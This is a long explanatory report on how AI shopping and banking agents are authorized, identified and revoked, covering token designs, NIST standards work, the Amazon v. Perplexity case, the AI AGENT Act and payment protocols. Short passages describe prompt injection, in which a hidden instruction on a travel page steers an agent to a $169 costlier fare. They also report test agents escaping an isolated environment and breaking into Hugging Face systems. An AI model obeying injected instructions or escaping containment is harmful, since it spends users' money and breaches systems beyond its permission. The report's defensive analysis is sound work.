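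The airline could instead ask the token's issuer before every sale whether the token is still valid, but *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that this slows every transaction. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests limiting how many times the agent can use a credential, because a fast program can do a lot of damage before even a short-lived token expires. For example, a token valid for one purchase limits the loss to one ticket.

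None of this stops orders that the airline has already accepted, such as an instruction from the agent to issue a ticket automatically if the fare falls below $500. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports small tests in which scheduled actions still went through when the system only canceled the task or only withdrew the authority at its source. They stopped when the service carrying them out also refused anything based on the old authority.

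A "stop" button should therefore contact every airline with a pending order and report each reply. Zhu and Wang's system can return "indeterminate" when the evidence is incomplete, and it never treats a timeout as success. A user who sees "indeterminate" should assume that she may own a ticket until the airline confirms otherwise.

### When one agent passes work to another

If the mandate permits it, a travel agent program might delegate the flight to one specialist program and the hotel to another. Each specialist's authority must be no wider than the delegating program's. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes this as a scope that narrows progressively along the chain. The flight specialist may be limited to two of the three approved airlines, but it cannot be given a fourth. If the first program's authority ends at 6 p.m., the specialist's must end by then too, a rule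 that *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies to every permission passed on. By the same logic, a program can add approval steps but cannot remove those the user set.

Money needs a stricter rule, because copying a spending limit can multiply the total that can be spent. If the user allows the first program $600 and it gives two specialists the same limit, neither has more than the user allowed, but together they have $1,200. In *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for AI agents, any amount a program hands over is subtracted from its own allowance. A program with $600 that gives a specialist $560 keeps $40. An early version accepted negative amounts, so handing over −$100 would have raised the first program's allowance from $600 to $700. The developers fixed this in the next release.

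Permission to buy a single ticket cannot be divided at all. Several specialists can search, but only one can have the right to buy.

The limits must also keep their meaning when they are passed to another company's program. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving program restate the limits as exact rules in its own system, and that the user or the sending program approve those rules before work begins. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation between agents.

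Revocation becomes harder each time one program delegates to another. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls it largely unsolved where programs pass along tokens that counterparties accept without contacting the issuer. The user may cancel the first program's authority while a specialist program it delegated to still holds a working token. An airline could trace each token back through the chain to the user, but longer chains would slow sales. With less delay, the first program could limit the risk by giving the specialist a token that lasts a few minutes and works for one purchase.

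## Proving who the agent is and whom it acts for

A mandate constrains an AI agent only if somebody can match each request to it. An airline that receives a message asking for a seat in the user's name cannot assume that she, or anything acting for her, sent it. Before selling the ticket, the airline may want to know five things:

1. Does a real person stand behind the request?
2. Which agent is calling?
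3. Did that person authorize this agent?
4. Does this particular request fall within her mandate?
5. Is the authority still in force?

A fare search requires none of these answers, while a purchase may require all of them.

### Does a real person stand behind the request?

Websites usually identify users by having them log in. With OpenID Connect, a common login standard, a user can log in to an airline's website through an identity service where she already has an account, such as her e-mail company. The airline then receives an ID token, a statement about her that the service has digitally signed with a secret key. The airline uses the matching public key to confirm that the service wrote the statement and that nobody has altered it. The airline still depends on the service's check of her identity, which may have gone no further than confirming that she controls an e-mail address.

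AI agents make a login weaker evidence that a person is present. Persona (2026), an identity-checking company, points out that an agent can pass all three classic authentication factors when a user has legitimately delegated access to it. The factors are something the user knows, such as a password, something she has, such as a phone, and something she is, such as a fingerprint. Her agent may have full control by Tuesday of a session she opened on Monday.

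A verifiable credential can carry better evidence of who the user is. Suppose a licensing office checks a user's documents and signs a credential containing her name, address and date of birth. She keeps it in a digital wallet, usually a phone app. When an airline asks for her name, the wallet shows her the request and, if she agrees, sends only her name with proof of the office's signature. The airline can check the proof without contacting the office, but it has to trust the office's original check and the wallet's protection against copying. The same format can describe a program or record a permission, so credentials can also help identify the agent and show what it is allowed to do.

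Some sites need to know only that an agent acts for a real person. South and colleagues suggest that sites trying to keep bots out could still admit AI agents acting for verified people. For example, an agent could look up its user's friends on a social network that has to check ages.

### Which agent is calling?

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates three things that "which agent" can mean: the trained model, the agent that someone has configured with instructions and tools, and the process running at a given moment. One model can power many agents, and one configured agent can run as thousands of simultaneous processes. An airline probably cares most about which provider will take responsibility for the agent if something goes wrong.

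A customized user-agent string, which Perplexity declined to use, would have been weak proof because any program can copy it. A signed web request is much harder to fake. The provider publishes a public key at its own web domain and keeps a secret key, which its agent uses to sign each request. The signature covers details such as the airline's address and the time. The airline fetches the public key and checks the signature. An impostor without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature, and a copied request soon expires.

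Web Bot Auth follows this approach. It is a project at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. *Agent Identity*, by shuji-bonji, groups Web Bot Auth with schemes that give agents portable identifiers on the open web. The airline can learn from a signature whose key signed the request, but nothing about the passenger or what she allowed.

A workload identity identifies a running process. Under SPIFFE, a standard for such identities, software in the data center checks properties of the process and issues it a short-lived certificate or token. The provider can then tell two copies of the same agent apart. An airline would have to trust the provider's data center to issue the certificates properly. Otsuka and colleagues add that this method "authenticates the container and not the content", because it shows that a trusted process is running but not what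 the process will do next.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying each agent's short-lived identity to a signature of its current code and model, and checking both at every critical operation. This would expose an agent that someone had altered, but the agent's behavior would still be unpredictable because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

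According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9 percent of organizations have taken the first step of treating their agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6 percent run their agents on shared API keys, which are fixed codes that give access to any program that has them.

An agent's limitations can matter as much as its identity. South and colleagues imagine a physician who uses a text-only AI agent in a telemedicine portal. The agent logs in with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as able to do whatever the physician can. It cannot process a specialist's video assessment, so it bases its diagnosis on the written records alone and adds a routine caveat that nobody notices. If the agent's credential had described this limitation, the portal could have asked a human to review the video.

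### Did that person authorize this agent?

OAuth is the standard way for a person to give one program limited access to her account with another company. A calendar service, for example, might use it to read her itinerary from an airline. If an airline offered OAuth for purchases, the user's AI agent could get access as follows:

1. The provider registers its agent with the airline and receives an identifier for it.
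2. The agent sends the user's browser to the airline's login page with a list of the permissions it wants, such as "view bookings" and "buy tickets".
3. The user logs in on the airline's page, reads the list and approves it. She does not give the agent her password.
4. The airline sends her browser back to the provider with a code that works once.
5. The provider exchanges the code for an access token, proving that it is the program that started the process.
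6. The agent attaches the token to each request. The airline checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the request.

OpenID Connect builds on these steps. In the fifth, the program also receives an ID token, which tells it who logged in.

The process relies on a human reading the list and pressing the button. An AI agent that controls a user's browser, as Comet's assistant did, might be able to approve its own permissions. Asking the user to approve them on a separate device would make that harder.

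South and colleagues extend OpenID Connect so that counterparties can check the user, the agent and the delegation together. The user first logs in to an identity service and registers her agent there. Her provider could handle the registration automatically when she creates the agent. She then authorizes it for a task. The result is three tokens:

- **The user's ID token** is the same statement about her that an ordinary login produces.
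- **The agent-ID token** gives the agent a unique identifier and can describe its abilities, limitations and connections to other systems.
- **The delegation token** carries the user's own signature and states what the agent may do. It also contains references to the other two tokens, such as digital fingerprints of their contents, so that nobody can reuse it for a different person or agent.

The delegation token can also include an expiry time, an address for checking whether the token has been revoked, and a short description of the goal. An airline could use that description to direct the agent to the right part of its booking system.

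An access token can also name both parties in a single record. For the flight home, a simplified one might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "example-identity-service",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-77c1" },
  "aud": "example-airline",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "flight_purchase",
    "route": "LIS-DEN",
    "tickets": 1
  }],
  "iat": 1797008400,
  "exp": 1797009000
}
```

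The issuer ("iss") signs the token. The subject ("sub") is the user, and the actor ("act") is the AI agent working for her. If the token left out the actor, the agent would appear to be the user. The audience ("aud") is the only company that should accept the token. The last two numbers are the times, in seconds, when the token was issued and when it expires, ten minutes later. The token omits the user's private price limit.

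South and colleagues' delegation token is stronger evidence than this one because the user signs it herself. But few people manage their own signing keys, so her phone or her provider's app would probably sign for her. If the provider controls the key, the airline has little more than the provider's word that she agreed.

*Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) proposes tying the delegation to the user's face. Her device encrypts the agent's identifier and the scope of its task, then adds redundant bits so that some errors can be corrected later. The device scans her face, converts the scan into bits and combines them with the message to make a delegation token. When the agent presents the token, an identity service combines it with the face data from her enrollment. If the two scans are similar enough, the service can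 use the redundant bits to correct the differences and recover the encrypted message. A second service decrypts the message and gives the agent its working credentials.

In a three-bit example, the message 1 becomes 111. If the new scan is 010, the device writes a 1 wherever the two strings differ, which gives the token 101. Comparing the token with the enrolled scan, 011, in the same way gives 110, and a majority vote restores the original 1. If a stranger had made the token with a scan of 100, the final comparison would have given 000. That decodes to 0, which would not match the digital fingerprint stored with the token.

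In tests on a set of face photographs, the system accepted 96 percent of genuine matches and no false ones. Rejecting the other 4 percent could be a problem because the service compares the scans only when the agent presents the token, and by then the user may be asleep. The service also has to trust that her device scanned a live face instead of a photograph. In the basic design, the service stores the enrolled face data unencrypted, although Benjamin and colleagues note that it could add other protection. If the data were stolen, the user could not change her face as she could a password.

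### Does this request fall within her mandate?

Ordinary OAuth permissions are often broad: permission to "buy tickets" would cover a first-class seat to Sydney. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows much more specific permissions. The route and ticket count in the example token use its format. The post also mentions transaction tokens, which are meant to carry the limits along when one program passes work to another. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single delegation well but not a chain of them.

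Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, argue that neither a login nor a delegation shows that a particular request is authorized. Their design creates evidence for each request, covering the agent, the action, the resource, the circumstances, the version of the rules, the time and a single-use number. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the private facts behind it. On the Denver errand, such a proof might show the airline that a fare is within the user's limit without disclosing the limit. Their prototype implements only part of the design and does not yet cover the circumstances.

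An agent could also get approval for a refundable ticket and then order a nonrefundable one. If the proof includes a fingerprint of the exact order approved, the airline can compare it with the order it receives and refuse the purchase if they differ. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández regard it as an unsolved problem, more broadly, to prove that the software carried out the action that the check approved.

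### Is the authority still in force?

South and colleagues explain that OAuth's designers wanted access to continue while the user was away. This lets an agent buy a ticket overnight, but it also means a valid token shows only what the user approved when she last dealt with the airline.

The airline may be able to look up a wallet credential in the issuer's published list of canceled credentials, as well as check its expiry time or ask the issuer. South and colleagues note that OpenID Connect already has well-tested support for revocation, but verifiable credentials would need more work to offer it at scale.

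A token can also be misused before it expires, because a bearer token works for anyone who holds it. NIST warns that such tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties the token to a secret key, which the agent must prove it holds with each request. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines advise US agencies and cloud companies on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens.

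No method in common use answers all five questions. The following table shows what each can establish for an airline, and on whose word.

| Method | What it can establish | Whom the airline must trust |
|---|---|---|
| OpenID Connect login | Who the account holder is | The identity service |
| Wallet credential | Facts about the person, or about an agent or permission | The issuer and the wallet software |
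| Signed web request | Which provider's agent is calling | The provider, and whoever controls its web domain |
| Workload identity | Which process is running | The provider's data center |
| OAuth access token | That the account holder approved this program, within broad limits and for a set time | Its own login system, and the provider that keeps the token |
| South and colleagues' three tokens | The person, the agent, the delegation, its limits and its expiry | The identity service and the software that signs for the user |
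| Biometric binding | That a particular person approved a particular agent and task | The user's device, the service holding her face data and the service issuing credentials |

### The NIST project and the standards bodies

In early 2026, NIST began planning a project to show how organizations can apply existing identity standards to AI agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) described it in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and invited comments from February 5 to April 2. They asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to link that action to a human's approval. They also asked how to keep tamper-proof records and limit the damage from prompt injection. NIST intends to produce a practice guide based on systems it builds in its laboratories with commercial products.

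The project focuses on agents that organizations use within their own systems, where they have more control. Its first stage excludes external agents from untrusted sources, and the project may not cover individuals' agents until later. It may therefore be some time before it helps an airline deal with a stranger's shopping agent.

The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Many of the published ones come from companies that sell identity products, and their proposals tend to resemble what they sell. SpruceID, which builds digital wallets, asked for signed authorization policies that different systems can verify independently. It also wanted any request for extra permission to contain enough context for a person to judge it later without having followed the agent's work. The password-manager company 1Password told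 NIST that agent identity is a set of separate problems, including enrolling an agent and checking the state of its software (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026, *NIST and AI agents*).

NIST ran a separate inquiry into the security of AI agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists companies that asked for unique agent credentials, narrow permissions and revocation at machine speed. Respondents agreed that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. The Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, urged NIST to start any discussion of agent security with identity, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

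In its August post, which drew on the comments, NIST advised against giving agents a person's password and called for separate agent credentials tied to the user. It acknowledged that consumer agents are harder to deal with, because a business has little control over them and may not be able to tell them from people. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is exploring credentials that would link an agent to its user, but NIST describes that work as early. For consumers, NIST said, the "secure path" must also be the "easy path", or people will keep sharing passwords. That seems right, since sharing a password takes seconds and works with almost any website.

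*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on October 27. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has published a summary of the comments and a resource hub on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is taking further comments on a rolling basis. The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". NCCoE has yet to publish the practice guide.

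The standards bodies have several overlapping proposals. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found two independent proposals named AAuth. Dick Hardt's version now feeds into work at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. The other, from Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. A third proposal, the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), combines existing standards into an overall design. In April, Otsuka and colleagues described it as an individual submission with unfinished security sections. By December, the IETF group on workload identity was working on it. A business building for AI agents today would be safer relying on plain OAuth than guessing which of these proposals will be adopted.

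### Privacy, small developers and dependence on issuers

Better proof of identity can create a more detailed record of the user's life. If one identity service confirms every request, it could record where she shops, which pharmacy she uses and when she applied for benefits. South and colleagues accept that OpenID Connect raises concerns about central records and about linking a person's activity across sites. They see verifiable credentials as a partial remedy, because users can disclose less and don't have to rely on a single identity service. An identity service can also give each site a different identifier for the same user, which makes it harder for sites to match their records about her.

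These protections have limits. The airline needs her real name whatever technology she uses, and a detailed description of an unusual agent could identify its owner. Quick revocation also conflicts with privacy if the airline has to ask the issuer about her credential before every sale. The airline can avoid singling her out by downloading a full list of canceled credentials, but the list may be out of date by the time the airline uses it.

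Small developers have a different worry, which is that sites may admit only agents from companies they recognize and block the rest or test them with CAPTCHAs. Otsuka and colleagues note the risk of a "two-tiered web" in their assessment of the OpenID Foundation's work on agents. Open standards partly address this, because a lone developer can publish a key and sign requests as easily as a large company. GoDaddy, which sells web domains, proposed an agent naming system based on domains, which are cheap. But a valid signature doesn't oblige a site to let the agent in, so a small developer would also need something like Zhang and Xu's rule against refusing agents that meet verifiable standards.

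Relying on a few issuers would also give them considerable power. If the user's identity service closed her account by mistake, her agent might lose access to the airline, the pharmacy and the bank at once. Verifiable credentials can spread that risk across several issuers, but each counterparty decides which issuers it accepts, and most may settle on the same few. Otsuka and colleagues found that current commercial products use incompatible credential formats and trust different authorities. Competition among these products may reduce dependence on any one company, but it makes it harder for an agent to use one credential everywhere.

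South and colleagues favor combining wallet credentials, which can carry detailed facts, with OpenID Connect tokens, which work with existing websites. Counterparties could also match the proof to the risk. An e-mail login may be enough to hold a seat for an hour, while access to medical records requires much stronger identity proofing.

### Why a valid credential can accompany an unwanted purchase

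Suppose the user's agent has the example token and is comparing flights from Lisbon to Denver. A hidden instruction on a travel page tells it to choose the most expensive fare within its limits. The agent buys a $599 ticket when a better one was available for $430, so the user pays $169 more than she needed to. The answer to all five questions is still yes. The user is a real person, the agent is the one she registered, and she did authorize it. The purchase fits the route and the price limit, and the token has six minutes left.

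The credential could not have prevented this, because it records what she permitted in advance, not why the agent chose this fare. Otsuka and colleagues list problems that no current technology or regulation solves, including how to check an agent's actions against its user's intentions. They doubt that more engineering alone will solve this one.

If the user saw the exact ticket and approved it, the airline would have direct evidence that she wanted it. But she would still not know about the $430 fare unless the agent showed it to her, and NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

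Good credentials may weaken a user's position in a dispute with an airline. If she shared her password with the agent, she can argue that the airline had no reason to think the software could buy anything for her. But a signed delegation naming the agent and the route is her own statement, which the airline could cite as evidence of apparent authority.

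## Buying from an online shop

An AI agent can buy from an online shop only if the shop lets it use the site. Some shops would rather block agents, because customers who browse for themselves see the shop's advertisements and recommendations. Amazon's case against Perplexity, over the assistant in the Comet browser, is the main American test of whether a shop can block agents.

### How the dispute began

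The two companies first clashed in November 2024 over an earlier Perplexity service, which placed customers' orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity itself managed. In the letter *Demand to Cease and Desist*, sent on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) complains that this arrangement made it hard for customers to return products. Perplexity agreed to stop until the companies reached terms.

Comet's assistant, by contrast, shops in the customer's own account. Amazon noticed it in August 2025, when the browser was identifying itself as Google Chrome. After Perplexity refused to identify the assistant, Amazon blocked it. According to Kaba, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that evaded the block.

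Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technologist's commentary on the case, points out that other browsers, including Vivaldi and Brave, often pose as Chrome too, because many websites work badly with browsers they don't recognize. But if Amazon is right that Perplexity designed the new version to get around the block, compatibility doesn't explain that version.

Amazon sued on November 4, 2025, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. It argued that AI agents must identify themselves, that Comet exposed customers to prompt injection, and that the assistant made shopping worse. For example, the assistant did not offer customers the option to add a product to a delivery already on its way.

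Educated Guesswork accepts that prompt injection is a real danger, since an attacker could hide instructions in a product photo. But ordinary browser flaws can do as much damage, and Amazon does not sue browser makers over them. It is more skeptical of Amazon's complaint about the shopping experience. Many Amazon searches return products that sellers have paid to promote, and someone who installs Comet may want an assistant that ignores those products.

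### The injunction and the appeal

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected there. Jones Day explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which the Ninth Circuit let a platform shut out a company to which users had willingly given their passwords. The Ninth Circuit paused her order before it took effect, Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

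To win under the federal statute, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without permission, or beyond the permission it had. It also had to show that Perplexity obtained information from a protected computer and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. In its August 4 decision, the Ninth Circuit got no further than the word "accessed". The judges described a purchase through Comet roughly as follows:

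1. The user asks the assistant to find a product.
2. Her browser requests the page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers reply with instructions for navigating the page.
5. The assistant carries them out in her browser, which again contacts Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court took this account largely from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and its allies. The judges read "access" to mean entering a computer system and concluded that only the user had entered Amazon's.

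Amazon's best reply was that the assistant stops working without its connection to Perplexity, so the user cannot be the only one accessing the store. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could install a smaller AI model on the user's computer that would work without the connection, and that Amazon would be no happier with that. But the commentary also identifies a weakness in the court's approach. A company could send commands to the user's browser that she never asked for, and they would still reach Amazon from her computer, so the source of the traffic is poor evidence of who is in control.

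The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because that company's own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook. They were also reluctant to read a criminal statute broadly. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, its customers might be criminally liable for helping, according to the law firm WSGR. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that the court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, because it rested partly on the possibility that the assistant would not choose the best price or product.

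Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "potentially destructive AI agents" (MLex, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

### How far the ruling reaches

The ruling was preliminary, and ZwillGen notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had permission to enter or whether Amazon had suffered enough loss. The court also left open whether a provider with more control over its agent might itself count as accessing a site.

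An agent that runs in a browser on the provider's own servers contacts the shop directly, so the provider cannot use Perplexity's main defense. The same request for a ticket could therefore expose one provider to a hacking claim and not another, depending on where the browser runs. WSGR advises providers to avoid direct connections between their systems and the sites their agents visit.

Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman expects the ruling to bring closer scrutiny of what providers do to help their users. A provider that did enough would become the responsible party, but how much is enough is undefined. Goldman thinks this could lead to inconsistent rulings and expensive lawsuits.

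### What a shop can still do

The court left Amazon free to set terms of service for its users. If those terms ban undisclosed agents, a customer who accepted them and uses one may be the one who breaks them. A shop is unlikely to want to sue its own customers, but it could threaten to close their accounts.

A contract claim against the provider is harder unless the provider also accepted the shop's terms. The shop might instead argue that the provider wrongfully induced customers to break their contracts with the shop. Ropes & Gray cites a case in which contract law succeeded where hacking law had not. LinkedIn failed to persuade the Ninth Circuit that hiQ, a company that copied public profiles, was probably breaking the anti-hacking statute. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.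 The comparison with Comet is imperfect, because hiQ did the copying itself and used fake profiles.

According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on September 21 that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. If Amazon can show that Comet doesn't communicate the way the court described, the August ruling may protect Perplexity less.

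The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating the Conditions of Use. Amazon said Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When it launched Muse, Meta had said the assistant uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

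An Amazon spokesperson compared agents such as Muse to online travel agencies, which respect an airline's decision about whether to work with them. The comparison fits Perplexity's 2024 service, which placed orders through its own accounts, better than it fits Comet. Comet works in the customer's own account, so using it is more like asking a brother to place the order for her.

Shops can also limit how many requests a visitor makes, or look for signs of automation, as Ropes & Gray suggests. These methods work best against agents that identify themselves or behave unlike people. An agent running in the customer's own browser is harder to detect, and a shop may turn away a human buyer by mistake.

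### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in Congress, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), would require the largest platforms to admit outside agents. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026 (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026), and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

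Many of the details come from the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Senator Warner's office published in June, and the introduced version may differ. The draft covers shops, social media, personal finance, AI and other online services with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Amazon would easily qualify, but most shops would not, and most airlines probably would not either.

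Under the AI AGENT Act, a user of a covered platform could appoint an agent to shop and manage her account on the same terms as she does. The platform would have to maintain an interface for these agents on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms". If it connected its own agent, it would have to offer competitors equivalent access. It could charge for heavy use in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour.

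The platform could refuse an agent if the provider had not registered, the agent repeatedly facilitated fraud, or the user had withdrawn her consent. It could also set privacy and security standards, which it would have to file publicly with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A provider whose agent did not meet them would have 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC. The FTC could overrule a refusal that was arbitrary or that the platform's own evidence did not support. A platform with a plausible security concern might defend a refusal fairly easily, and it could keep the agent out until the provider fixed the problem.

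Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the interface. The FTC could let them register by attesting that they comply. The FTC or an approved certifier would evaluate each registration within 180 days. The draft treats a user who runs her own agent as a provider, so she would have to register too.

The agent's duties resemble those of a human representative:

- protect the user's data, and never use it for advertising or profiling
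- follow her directions and reasonable expectations
- avoid benefiting itself at her expense, or causing her foreseeable harm
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep records of its actions and show them to her on request
- pass its authority to another company's agent only with her specific permission

No contract could waive these duties. The draft places them on the software, which cannot be sued, and requires the provider to take reasonable measures to ensure compliance. A pattern of violations would count against the provider, but the draft is less clear about what happens after a single bad purchase.

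The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the introduced bill does not address agents that control the user's own browser. The bill would instead give agents a separate means of access. Comet's assistant could register and use it, but if the assistant kept shopping through the ordinary web page, its legal position would still depend on the courts. The bill also does not settle when an agent's purchase binds the user or who pays for the agent's mistakes.

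### Should shops have to admit agents?

The main argument for compulsory access is competition. Senator Warner's office (2026) argues that the bill would let startups compete with the biggest technology companies on equal terms. Without a right of access, a shop that sells advertising or runs its own assistant can exclude an agent because it is too good at finding cheaper products. The customer also has little bargaining power, since she must accept the shop's terms to keep her account. Zhang and Xu base their proposed rule against such refusals on similar reasoning.

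Some arguments for user control don't go this far. The Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief opposing Amazon's reading of the hacking laws and argued that those laws should not penalize tools that automate a user's access to her own information. Someone could agree and still think a shop should be free to block such tools.

Security is the most serious objection to mandatory access. Davis Wright Tremaine asks how far it would give attackers new ways into a platform. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Warner cited the incident when he introduced the bill, but it is weak evidence about mandatory access because those agents exploited vulnerabilities and had not been given access. An agent with legitimate access that follows instructions in a malicious product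 listing is closer to the risk the bill would create.

Shops would also lose some control over how they make money, because an agent that must put its user first may ignore advertisements and impulse offers. Sellers may then try to influence the agent instead. These changes would hurt shops that depend on advertising, but that isn't a good reason to deny customers the choice of using an agent. A better reason for caution is that the law hasn't settled who pays for an agent's mistakes, and a platform that must admit an agent can't avoid those mistakes by turning it away. A duty to admit agents would be easier to justify if Congress settled that question at the same time.

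### Paying for the flight

Suppose an airline lets the user's agent shop on its site, and the agent finds a refundable ticket for $540. If the agent only enters her saved card number, the airline and the card issuer see an ordinary online purchase. Technology and payment companies have developed several ways to give them more information about such a purchase.

Google published AP2, the protocol behind the mandates for the Denver errand, in September 2025. The airline first signs the exact order, committing itself to the price and contents. If the user is present, her device shows her the order and she signs it. Her signature gives the airline evidence that she approved this ticket and the issuer evidence that she approved this payment. If she is asleep, the airline and issuer can check only that the purchase fits the limits she signed earlier.

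OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month, along with a checkout inside ChatGPT. It is mainly a common format for placing orders:

1. The agent tells the shop what the user wants, and the shop returns the full price.
2. The user confirms the purchase in ChatGPT.
3. The shop receives a payment token that works only for that shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time.
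4. The shop accepts or declines the order and charges the token.

The shop remains the seller and handles delivery and returns. Unlike AP2, the first version of the protocol did not give the shop the user's own signature on the order, so the shop had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the user had confirmed it. That version was also designed for a user who was present to confirm.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, helps shops decide which agents to admit. Visa vets the agents, and an approved agent signs its web requests much as it would under Web Bot Auth. The signature is valid at one shop for a short time and shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. A related program, Visa Intelligent Commerce, replaces the user's card number with a token for the agent. The user sets payment instructions and confirms them with a passkey, and Visa can compare a later payment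 with those instructions.

Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, also requires agents to register. It gives them "agentic tokens", which stand in for the card and let the issuer recognize that an AI agent made the purchase.

The schemes overlap, and a shop can use more than one. The table compares their original designs.

| Scheme | What the shop learns | What the card issuer learns | If the user is absent |
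|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user signed this order, or limits that cover it | The user signed this payment, or limits that cover it | Her earlier signature proves only the limits |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The AI company reports that she confirmed the order | Little more than from an ordinary card payment | The first version was not designed for this |
| Visa's schemes | Visa has approved the agent | The payment uses a token issued for an agent | Visa can compare the payment with her earlier instructions |
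| Mastercard Agent Pay | Mastercard has registered the agent | A registered agent made the payment | The token shows what she allowed in advance |

A shop can refuse an agent that is registered with a card network. Visa's approval might reassure Amazon that an assistant is not a criminal's bot, but Amazon might block the assistant anyway because it would skip the sponsored products. A small developer would need approval from both the network and the shop, and the card issuer could still decline the payment.

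An airline that wants agents' business could let an agent buy a refundable ticket in the user's absence, within limits she has signed, because she can cancel it later. For a nonrefundable ticket, the airline could require her to approve the exact order before the sale.

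## Using the user's bank account

An AI agent with a payment card can buy a plane ticket without access to the user's bank account. It needs that access for other errands, such as checking that her salary has arrived, paying the electricity bill or moving spare cash into savings. American banks have several ways to let one person act on another's account, but nearly all of them are designed for a human delegate.

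### Routes into someone else's account

Suppose the user wants her brother to help with her banking. Practice varies, but American banks usually offer some or all of these routes:

| Route | What the bank usually checks | What it allows | Could software use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint owner | The brother's name, address, date of birth and taxpayer number, as for any new customer | He can spend or withdraw everything | No, because software cannot own money or pass the check |
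| Authorized signer | His identification and signature, often at a branch | He can write checks and make withdrawals but does not own the money | Not in its own name |
| Power of attorney | The document and his identification | He can do whatever the document permits | No, though he may use software for some of the work |
| View-only access | Often just the user's invitation and a code sent to his phone or e-mail | He can see balances and transactions | Technically yes, if the bank's terms allow it |
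| Third-party data access | The user's own login, and the company that collects the data | The company can read the accounts she selects | Yes |

Joint ownership of a bank account gives away the most, because the other owner could empty the account and their creditors might be able to reach the money. A signer or the holder of a power of attorney has to use the money for the account's owner, and a bank often has a legal duty to accept the power of attorney. Proxy access gives one person a separate login to see or manage another's account, and it can be limited to viewing. It would suit an AI agent well, because the bank could tell the agent from the user and cut the agent off without changing the user's password.

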